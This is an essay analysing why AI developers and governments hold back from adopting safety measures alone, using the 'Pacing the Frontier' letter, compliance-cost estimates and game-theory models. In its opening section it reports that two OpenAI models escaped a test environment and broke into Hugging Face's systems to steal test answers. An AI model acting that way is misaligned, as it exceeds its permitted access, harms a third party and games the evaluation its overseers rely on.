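# Why no one wants to adopt AI safety rules first, and what a common start date can change

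## The argument in outline

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of several rival AI companies wrote that the world may need more time to deal with the risks of AI, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its development. Executives and politicians often take the same position on other costly safety rules. They would accept a rule if their rivals did, but they won't go first. A natural, practical proposal is to have everyone adopt the rule on the same day. Whether that would work depends on why nobody goes first.

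### The letter

The signatories worried about the automation of AI research. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already use those models for much of their own programming, and the signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating the research as well. Each generation of models might then help build the next one faster than people could understand or control it, which is called recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed, shortly before the letter, that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

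The letter asks only that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, on the day the list appeared. It had 1,134 entries, of which 267 were anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 by 2 August. Several signatories run the research they want to be able to slow, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies,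 and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Support was uneven, though. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduced a rough calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by the headcounts on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's xAI was missing. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused rival labs of a discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web noted in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). So the letter is good evidence that many insiders, some very senior, believe that competition stops their companies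 from slowing alone. It is much weaker evidence that they are right, because a company that would rather not slow down has good reason to say that it cannot.

The 70 personal comments in akrolsmir's copy show that the signatories also disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean turning more of the industry's effort towards safety, not doing less research.

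The signatories also disagreed about who should be in charge. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments and wanted binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement conflicted, because he opposes regulatory capture, in which established firms bend the rules to their own advantage. His colleague Dylan Moore added that the United States should not slow while its competitors advance. The signatories therefore share a fairly narrow position, that the option to slow down should exist and that competition discourages anyone from using it alone.

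### The actors and what they might adopt

Governments face a version of the developers' choice. In September 2026 more than twenty national leaders, including the prime ministers of Norway, Singapore, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment and for independent evaluation, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Individual US states have also passed laws on frontier AI, and the lead lawmakers behind three of them described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which the New York State Assembly published. A government that regulates alone worries that developers will take their work elsewhere. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft,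 gives that fear as the reason most countries were warier of regulating too much than too little.

A safety measure, in what follows, is any rule or practice that is meant to lower the risk from AI and that costs its adopter money, time or capability. Such measures differ enormously in price, and three examples show the range:

- Publishing a safety framework. The developer sets out in a public document which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The main costs are staff time and the embarrassment of breaking its word later.
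- Delaying a release for outside testing. Independent evaluators get some weeks with a finished model before customers do. The developer earns nothing from the model in those weeks, and a rival may launch first.
- Limiting the pace of research. The developer deliberately takes longer to build its next model, or restricts how far AI systems may do the building. Here the developer gives up some of the progress on which its position in the market rests.

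The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked international agreements in a similar way in September 2026. He expected the United States and its adversaries to find it hard to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement. He also argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up relatively little strategic advantage. If he is right, the strategic advantage lost under a limit depends a good deal on how tight the limit is.

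### Why a group may not do what all its members want

The reasoning behind the letter is older than AI and rests on a few ideas from economics. Suppose five companies are each deciding whether to pay for a month of extra safety testing. A company that tests pays the full $10 million itself, so this is a private cost. Its testing also makes a serious accident less likely, which is a shared benefit because such an accident would hurt the whole industry. Each company's testing is worth $4 million to every one of the five, including any that don't test. These figures are invented and leave out any sales that a company loses to its rivals.

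If all five companies test, each spends $10 million, receives $20 million in benefit, and comes out $10 million ahead. A company that tests alone spends $10 million, receives $4 million, and loses $6 million. A company that skips the test while the other four go ahead receives $16 million and spends nothing, so it gains more than the $10 million it would have gained by testing too. Economists call this free riding, which means sharing in a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Each company does better by not testing, whatever the others do, so none of them tests and none gains anything. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing course alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and here all five companies would prefer the outcome in which they all test.

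The economist Mancur Olson made the general claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often will not act together to further it, because each has an incentive to leave the effort to the others, and that the difficulty grows with the size of the group. Olson acknowledged that a group can still succeed if it has selective incentives, which reward members who contribute or penalize those who don't. It can also succeed if one member gains so much from the shared benefit that providing it alone is still worthwhile.

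Those exceptions matter for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and Olson's reasoning applies most strongly to large groups. His book does not imply that a few large companies, each with a great deal to lose from an accident, must fail to act.

### The argument

With these notions in hand, the case for a common date runs as follows.

1. A safety measure costs the actor that adopts it.
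2. It costs that actor more while its rivals have not adopted it.
3. Much of the benefit goes to others.
4. So each actor waits for the rest, though all would prefer that all adopt.
5. If all adopt on a common date, the extra cost in premise 2 disappears.

Therefore, a common date can unlock the adoption of measures that nobody would adopt alone.

Premise 1 is doubtful for some measures. According to thezvi, developers invest so little in safety that moving resources into it would be in each company's selfish interest. Where that is true, a company has no reason to wait for others, and the argument does not apply. The argument concerns only measures that leave a company worse off if it adopts them alone.

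The extra cost in premise 2 is the exposure cost, which is what an adopter loses to rivals only because they have not yet adopted the same measure. If a developer holds a model back for a month of testing and its competitors do not, some customers will go to the competitors. Axios went further, writing that a lab or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky was critical, writing of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web). He is right that nothing physically prevents a developer from stopping. But the premise is that stopping alone has a high cost, and neither his remark nor the letter can establish how high.

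Premise 3 is the shared benefit from the example of the five companies. The word "much" is needed because a developer keeps part of the benefit of its own caution. An accident with its model would damage its own reputation first.

Premise 4 has two halves, and the comments on the letter mostly support the first, that each actor waits. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Shantanu Jain of OpenAI thought individual companies and countries had an interest in going as fast as possible, even if humanity would do better with a slower arrival. Reynolds-Haertle's remark fits someone who would slow down if the others did, while an actor with the interests Jain describes might keep going even then. The first half also has exceptions. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators access much like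 an employee's, without waiting for his rivals.

The second half of premise 4, that every actor would prefer that all adopt, is more doubtful than the first. When Zuckerberg attacked the rival labs, he did not sound like someone whose competitors were all that kept him from adopting. The letter also gives no evidence of what the Chinese government or Chinese developers want, since it came from employees of mostly American companies. The Next Web also reported that the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Jeff Klingner of Google was more hopeful. He thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at the various labs saw that the others also wanted to slow down. That could help actors who want to slow down but don't know that others do too, though it would not sway an actor that prefers to race.

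A common date is a day fixed in advance on which all parties put an agreed measure into effect. Premise 5 is close to true by definition, because if the exposure cost exists only because rivals have not adopted the measure, it disappears once they do. If every frontier developer begins a month of outside testing under the same rule on 1 January, none will lose customers to a rival that skipped the test. Nolan reported that the labs wanted a similar arrangement, with neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

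But premise 5 covers only part of the problem. A common date removes the disadvantage of going first, but it does not reduce the temptation to free ride. In the example of the five companies, each would still be $6 million better off if it skipped the test while the other four complied.

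## What an adopter loses by going first

How much a common start date can achieve depends on how much of a safety measure's cost comes from going first. This part of the cost, the first-mover disadvantage, is what the measure costs an actor that adopts it alone minus what it would cost that actor if its rivals adopted it at the same time. It consists of the total exposure cost the actor bears until its rivals follow, plus any loss that continues afterwards, such as customers who never come back.

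The loss from going first lasts only until rivals adopt the same rules, so if they follow after six months, the first mover is at a disadvantage for six months. People often confuse this loss with the burden of compliance, which remains when everyone complies. An audit that takes 1,000 hours of staff time takes that long whether or not a competitor has one too. People also confuse it with the lasting advantage of a rival that never complies. No start date can end that advantage, because a date affects only those who accept it.

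### A three-month delay, alone and together

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from its current models. If it and its rivals all release new models in January, each will earn $120 million a month, because better models attract new customers and uses. The developer is considering three months of outside testing before the release, which would cost $10 million. These figures are invented and leave out any benefit from the testing.

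If nobody tests, the developer earns $1,440 million over the year. If it tests alone, its rivals release in January and take some of its customers. It then earns $70 million a month until April and, because a few of those customers stay away, $115 million a month for the rest of the year. Its total after the fee is $1,235 million, which is $205 million less than if nobody tests. If everyone tests for the same three months, the developer keeps its customers. It earns $100 million a month until April and $120 million a month afterwards, for a total of $1,370 million after the fee, which is $70 million less than if nobody tests. Of the $205 million the developer loses by testing alone, $70 million is therefore the compliance cost and $135 million is the first-mover disadvantage.

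A common date changes the developer's decision only if it values the testing within a certain range. If it thinks that testing by everyone is worth $150 million to it, it will refuse to test alone but would gain from a rule under which all test. If it thinks the testing is worth only $50 million, it would lose even if all its rivals tested too. A single holdout adds to the developer's losses. If one rival releases in January regardless, and the developer earns $90 million a month during the delay instead of $100 million, it loses an extra $30 million with every new model for as long as the rival stays out.

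### What developers lose

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes the same problem for a code of good research practice. A laboratory that adopts the code alone pays for documentation, disclosure and hostile testing of its own claims, while its rivals use their greater speed to gain funding, staff and market position. Navaie gives no figures for these effects. The published figures on AI rules mostly measure compliance costs, mainly paperwork.

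The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that this comes to 333 hours per company, though with only five companies it would be 1,000. Industry groups told the bureau that its estimate was much too low. Rinehart asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. He also cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that agencies often base such estimates on their analysts' personal judgment. One agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million.

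Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, again used chatbots, this time to estimate the work of complying with New York's RAISE bill, which at the time included regular outside audits. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These hours are simulated, and New York has since changed the law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law's additional duties now apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Even the highest estimate is small for such a company. At about $100 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers, 2,810 hours would cost roughly $283,000, less than 0.06% of $500 million.

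European estimates look more alarming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or increase development costs by as much as 17%. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a study from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For a model that costs $100 million to train, 17% would be $17 million, while €400,000 would be about 0.5% of the training cost. These upper estimates are too far apart for either to be a reliable guide to what a frontier developer would pay.

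Companies would still have to do nearly all of this paperwork under a common rule, and it may burden small developers more than large ones, since a fixed number of hours is harder for a small developer to absorb. A common rule can also make compliance easier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article that disputes the idea that safety rules slow AI down much, reports that most leading Chinese models passed the government's mandatory review within weeks once developers had standard documents to file. When companies expect a rule, one that adopts a measure early is at a disadvantage only until the law requires it of everyone. The expectation can also help fund the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that staff often win money for this kind of work by pointing to laws that are in force or on their way.

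Moving people and computers from capability work to safety work can cost far more than paperwork. OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). If a developer of that size moved a tenth of its research budget to safety, it would give up $500 million worth of capability research a year. Under a common rule its progress would still slow, but so would its rivals', so it would roughly keep its place in the market. The place it would lose by acting alone is therefore an exposure cost, while the delay in getting better models is a compliance cost.

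There is at least one real case of a release delay. Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, reached the Chinese public about six months late because regulators had to finish a security assessment first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Chinese media reports that blamed the country's new rules. But Baidu's rivals at home also needed approval, so the case is mostly evidence of what a delay looks like under a common rule, and we can't use it to estimate how many customers a developer would lose by waiting alone.

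Investors may punish a delay more severely than customers do. Trout points out that in early 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, and a start-up that stops growing may lose its backers and have to close or sell itself. Trout suspects that many founders therefore fear falling behind more than being liable for a rare disaster. He bases this on the finances of start-ups in general, not on a case of a developer losing investors over a safety measure. A common rule would remove the fear of falling behind, although investors might still pay less for an industry that grows more slowly. Staff could also leave for a faster rival, but some might prefer a slower developer, given how many employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

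The cost of disclosure is harder to divide between the two kinds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as a rigorous outside evaluation of a developer's systems and practices and a check of its safety claims. Both require deep access to non-public information. Rivals would like that information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that even ordinary customer access can be enough to extract a model's training data or train an imitation of the model.

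Goyal and colleagues also measured how much access an auditor needs. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how far each could see inside a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than a deeper look inside when the task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. But seeing inside the model was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. So a developer can sometimes give auditors more computing power instead of revealing more of the model, but this works worst where the auditor suspects the developer of cheating.

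In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that evaluators working in their offices might take proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. Requiring every developer to admit evaluators would not remove this risk. Secrets may then leak from any developer to any other, and the developer with the best secrets loses the most. Under a common rule, more evaluators would also work at several companies in succession. Published documents are easier to control. California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* explains.

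The table compares five measures for a frontier developer. The size in the first row is based on published estimates of hours, and the other sizes are rough judgments.

| Measure | Size of the cost | Exposure cost | What remains when all comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Small: hundreds to a few thousand hours a year | Rivals can read the plans | Staff time, and penalties for breaking the framework |
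| Outside audit | Small in hours, possibly large in secrets | Unaudited rivals learn secrets and reveal none | Fees, staff time and some leaks, worst for the leader |
| Testing delay | Grows with every month | Customers and investors go to rivals that released sooner | Income from the new model arrives later |
| Stronger security | Moderate, rising steeply against the ablest attackers | Research runs more slowly than at laxer rivals | Equipment and inconvenience, minus the thefts prevented |
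| Limit on research pace | Largest | Market position, staff and investors | Better models arrive later for everyone |

The penalties in the first row can be large. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

### What governments lose

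The fear that strict rules drive developers away is based mostly on assertion. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) repeats the warning but names no developer that has moved and gives no figures. OpenAI made a similar prediction to the British government in 2025, but it had an obvious interest in lighter rules.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that 43% of British founders surveyed by Tech Nation, a British organization for technology start-ups, said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Those founders may not move, however, and Tech Nation linked the problem of possible departures to shortages of talent and capital, not to AI rules. The article also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to its capital markets, bankruptcy rules, immigration policy and labor markets. If she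 is right, much of the investment that a strict government loses would have gone elsewhere anyway, and a common rule would not bring it back.

There is better evidence that companies withhold products. In a 2025 ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws, and that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Withholding products also hurt these companies, because they gave up customers. If every large market had the same rule, a company would gain nothing by skipping one. Moving its headquarters helps a company even less when the rule covers everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based.

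A country whose developers slow down or leave may also come to depend on foreign models. Going first creates this risk only for the few countries that have frontier developers. The rest already depend on foreign models and would still do so under a common rule.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes three assumptions behind the fear of military disadvantage: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow a country enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Against the first, it cites a popular leaderboard on which users compare chatbots, where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But a chatbot ranking is a poor measure of military strength, and a narrow lead can also justify the fear, because a country that is only months ahead can lose its lead by waiting a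 few months. A common rule puts neither country behind if both really comply, but if one cheats, the other is at a disadvantage for as long as the cheating lasts.

A government that acts alone can also expect blame at home. At a US Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both described AI as a contest that America had to win against China. A politician who slows only American companies gives opponents an easy line of attack, though nobody can reliably measure the political damage. A common rule weakens that attack, but voters may still resent the rule's cost.

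### When the measure pays its adopter

A company has no reason to wait for its rivals before adopting a measure that pays for itself, but some measures only partly pay for themselves. One example is security for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A developer that secures its weights protects its own investment whether or not its rivals do the same, because anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, other people soon built a family of models on them.

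Trout distinguishes making models reliable from preventing rare catastrophes. Developers already work hard to stop their models from making things up, because customers want reliable answers and the company that fixes the problem will win business. Preventing rare catastrophes brings no dependable advantage in the market. Security falls partly into each category. Keeping out a competitor or a criminal mostly pays for itself. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service probably costs far more, and if thieves used a stolen model for cyberattacks, much of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Strict security also slows research when a company's engineers must ask permission to access the weights and their rivals' engineers don't. That slowdown is an exposure cost, and it can outweigh what the company gains from the last layers of protection.

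Developers would therefore probably adopt the profitable security measures on their own and hold back on the rest. A common start date for security would change little unless it required more than developers would choose for themselves. Even then the burden would be uneven, because many developers give their weights away. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a count in which 65.7% of the foundation models released in 2023 were open source. A developer that publishes its weights gains nothing by locking them up, and a rule forcing it to do so would burden it more than its rivals, even if they all started on the same day.

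## Free riding or waiting: two different problems

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with ice hockey players who would not wear helmets. After a stick badly injured the head of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, Newsweek reported on why so many others still played without protection. One player admitted that this was foolish but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't". He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Don Awrey, shaken by Green's injury, promised to start wearing one whatever anybody said, but he still wasn't doing so when Schelling wrote the paper.

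According to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times, hockey players who skate without helmets almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret, though Schelling's paper mentions no such vote. These players sound a lot like executives who would accept a safety rule if their rivals did.

But we can't tell from a vote for the rule how players would behave under it. Newsweek gave several reasons for going without a helmet. Some players feared ridicule, which would fade once everyone wore one, leaving them no reason to take theirs off. Others believed that a helmet made them play worse. If they were right, each would still gain by removing his own while his opponents kept theirs on, so the league would have to punish anyone who did. Both groups might vote for a helmet rule, but only those who feared ridicule would keep to it without referees.

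### A model with five actors

Schelling studied such choices with a graph. The horizontal axis counts how many others have made a particular choice, such as wearing a helmet. One line shows a person's payoff from making the same choice, and another shows the payoff from not making it. Wherever the first line is higher, the person does better by joining in. Schelling mostly assumed that everyone was in the same position and that each could only say yes or no.

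A simple formula, which is not Schelling's own, applies his method to safety measures. Each of *n* actors gets a benefit *b* for every actor that adopts the measure, itself included, and pays a compliance cost *c* if it adopts. An adopter also bears an exposure cost of up to *d* while its rivals hold back. An actor that stays out gains up to *g* at the expense of rivals that have adopted, which is the free-riding gain. If *x* is the share of the other actors that have adopted, the exposure cost is *d*(1 − *x*) and the free-riding gain is *gx*. Adopting therefore pays when

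*b* − *c* > *d*(1 − *x*) + *gx*

The left side is what an actor gains from its own adoption, minus the cost of compliance. The right side is what the actor loses to its rivals by adopting. The benefit from the other adopters does not appear, because the actor receives it whether or not it adopts.

In the earlier example of a three-month testing delay, *c* was $70 million and *d* was $135 million. For the five companies that considered a month of testing, *b* was $4 million, *c* was $10 million, and *d* and *g* were zero.

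The next example has five actors, with *c* = 1 and the other numbers varying. The table shows how adopting changes an actor's payoff, depending on how many of the other four have already adopted. The numbers are invented, and only their signs matter.

| Case | No others | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance problem (*b* = 4.5, *d* = 6, *g* = 2) | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
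| Prisoner's dilemma (*b* = 2, *d* = 6, *g* = 2) | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Chicken (*b* = 4.5, *d* = 1, *g* = 5) | +2.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

### The assurance problem

In an assurance problem, each actor wants to adopt if enough others do, and not otherwise. With *b* = 4.5, an actor that adopts alone loses 2.5, while one that joins four adopters gains 1.5. There are two equilibria. In one, nobody adopts and each actor gets 0, which is better than adopting alone. In the other, everyone adopts and each actor gets 21.5, compared with 20 if it dropped out.

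Schelling described people stuck in the worse equilibrium as "everyone waiting for the others to switch". Communication may be enough to get them out of it, because nobody has a reason to refuse once each expects the rest to switch. A common date can create that expectation. If all five actors believe the others will adopt on 1 January, each does best by adopting that day too. Afterwards the arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because each does best by keeping to the rules as long as the others do.

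But the date has to be credible. An actor here will adopt only if it expects more than 62.5% of the others to do so, which is an average of more than 2.5 of the four. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that all four will adopt and a 50% chance that none will. Adopting then has an expected payoff 0.5 lower than staying out, so it waits. If it thinks the chances are 70% and 30%, the expected payoff is 0.3 higher than staying out, so it adopts. An announced date that most of the actors doubt will therefore pass without anyone adopting, even though they all wanted the measure.

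### The prisoner's dilemma

With *b* = 2, adopting makes an actor worse off however many others have adopted. For example, an actor whose four rivals have all adopted gets 9 if it adopts and 10 if it doesn't. Yet all five would prefer universal adoption, which gives each of them 9, to universal refusal, which gives each 0, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

As with the five companies, a common date alone cannot solve this problem, because each actor gains 1 by breaking its promise even if it is sure the others will keep theirs. Solving it requires a penalty greater than 1 for staying out, such as a fine or the loss of a government contract.

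A common start date still matters once there is a penalty. With a fine of 1.5, an actor gains 0.5 by adopting when all the others have, but it still loses 3.5 by adopting alone. The fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which the actors can still end up waiting for one another. Only a fine above 5 would make each actor adopt regardless of what the others did. A common date therefore lets a government or an industry body use a smaller penalty.

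An agreement can be worthwhile even if some parties don't join. Schelling looked for the smallest group whose members would do better if they all adopted than if nobody did. In this example, that group has three members. Each of them gets 2, while the two outsiders get 7.5 each without adopting. The three would resent that, but if they could bind one another to the agreement, they would still be better off than if everyone refused. This is one reason some treaties take effect only after a set number of countries have joined.

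Schelling also showed that secrecy can turn an assurance problem into a prisoner's dilemma. People may be content to go unarmed if they can see that everyone else is unarmed, but if weapons are easy to conceal, each person may prefer to carry one regardless. He suggested that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons, and he wondered whether the same reasoning applied to countries with nuclear arms. Hidden cheating on a safety measure is likely to bring a larger free-riding gain, because rivals take longer to respond.

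### Chicken

The third possibility is chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both, so a driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve. In the model, chicken arises when an actor loses little by going first but gains a lot by staying out while others adopt. With *d* = 1 and *g* = 5, an actor gains 2.5 by adopting alone and loses 1.5 by adopting after everyone else.

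Three actors then adopt and two stay out. Each adopter gets 12 and each outsider gets 17.25, although each would get 21.5 if all five adopted. In a similar example from Schelling, a driver has good reason to carry a tow cable if few other drivers do, but little reason if most do.

A common date without a penalty would not keep the last two actors in, and it might do harm. The three that would have adopted early could wait for the date instead. Others could use the time to convince everyone that they would never adopt, so that the rest would give way, just as a driver wins at chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

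### Which problem do frontier developers face?

An influential early account is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked for OpenAI at the time. They argued that many AI companies would like to develop their systems more safely than competition allows, because a company that cuts its spending on safety can move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs too. They called this a collective action problem, meaning that all would do better by cooperating, yet each believes it is in its interest not to, given what it expects the others to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, not cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do. Their definition doesn't require that, so it also covers assurance problems.

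They identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate. In the model, it expects a higher *x*.
- Shared upside: each gains more when all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others do not, so *d* is smaller.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation, so *g* is smaller.
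- Shared downside: each does worse when nobody cooperates.

Trust and incentives also affect each other. A company that has less to gain by cheating is easier to trust, and its rivals then have more reason to cooperate.

Askell and her coauthors did not settle which game AI companies are playing, but they pointed out that a Stag Hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma. "Stag Hunt" is another name for an assurance problem, and refers to hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. Any change in payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but the reverse is often not true.

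Askell and colleagues assumed that being first is valuable, but they presented their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios because late entrants to a market often do better. Late entrants can learn from the leader's research, and they know more about customers and regulation. If late entrants also do better in AI, there is less reason to race.

#### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

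Many later writers have been more definite. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does best by racing, whatever the others do. Dasdan thinks an agreement on AI would be even harder to enforce than one on nuclear weapons, partly because barriers to entry are low, civilian and military uses overlap, and it is difficult to check what others are doing. The paper's test case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. But two armies already at war have far less reason to hold back than companies or countries at peace, so the case is weak evidence about whether AI developers would break an agreement they wanted.

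The political version of the argument concerns China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that an American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically important field. The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investments.

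This is an argument about *d*, the loss from stopping while a rival continues. That loss is large in an assurance problem too. To show that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, the institute would have to show that at least one would keep racing even if it were certain the other had stopped. That depends on *g*. Alibaba's plan is not evidence about *g*, because Alibaba announced it while its American rivals were racing.

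#### The case for an assurance problem

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a country would not want to win such a race even if its rival held back. The paper accepts, for the sake of argument, the main claim of those who want to race, that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and draws three consequences from it.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China would have reason to see an American project to build it as a threat to its survival, and might attack the project's data centers before the work was finished. Such a system would also be extremely dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain so much power at home that democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed and rational states would prefer mutual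 restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance problem, and think states could escape it if they could verify one another's restraint.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest for a limit on the race to superintelligence. It applies much less to ordinary safety measures, because no state would attack a data center over a skipped month of testing. It also concerns states, not companies, so a developer could still profit by releasing its model while rivals waited for their tests to finish.

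A developer can gain by racing even if an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, though many people assume otherwise. The relevant benefit, *b*, depends on how much one actor's restraint lowers the danger, not on how bad the catastrophe would be. A developer might fear extinction and still think that its own restraint would barely change the odds, because four rivals would go on taking the same risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize even though a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what they all have at stake. In the model, part of the danger each laboratory creates falls on the others.

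In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing adds to several risks, that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. If racing does affect opponents this way, a country should not treat *x* as fixed, because its own choice partly determines how many others hold back.

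#### How much does the winner take?

The size of the prize affects both *d* and *g*, but the two have different effects. If the exposure cost in the table's assurance problem doubles from 6 to 12, an actor still gains 1.5 by adopting when all four others have, but now loses 1 when only three have. It is still an assurance problem, but a single likely holdout can stop everyone from adopting. If the free-riding gain doubles from 2 to 4 instead, an actor loses 0.5 by adopting even when all the others have, so the problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

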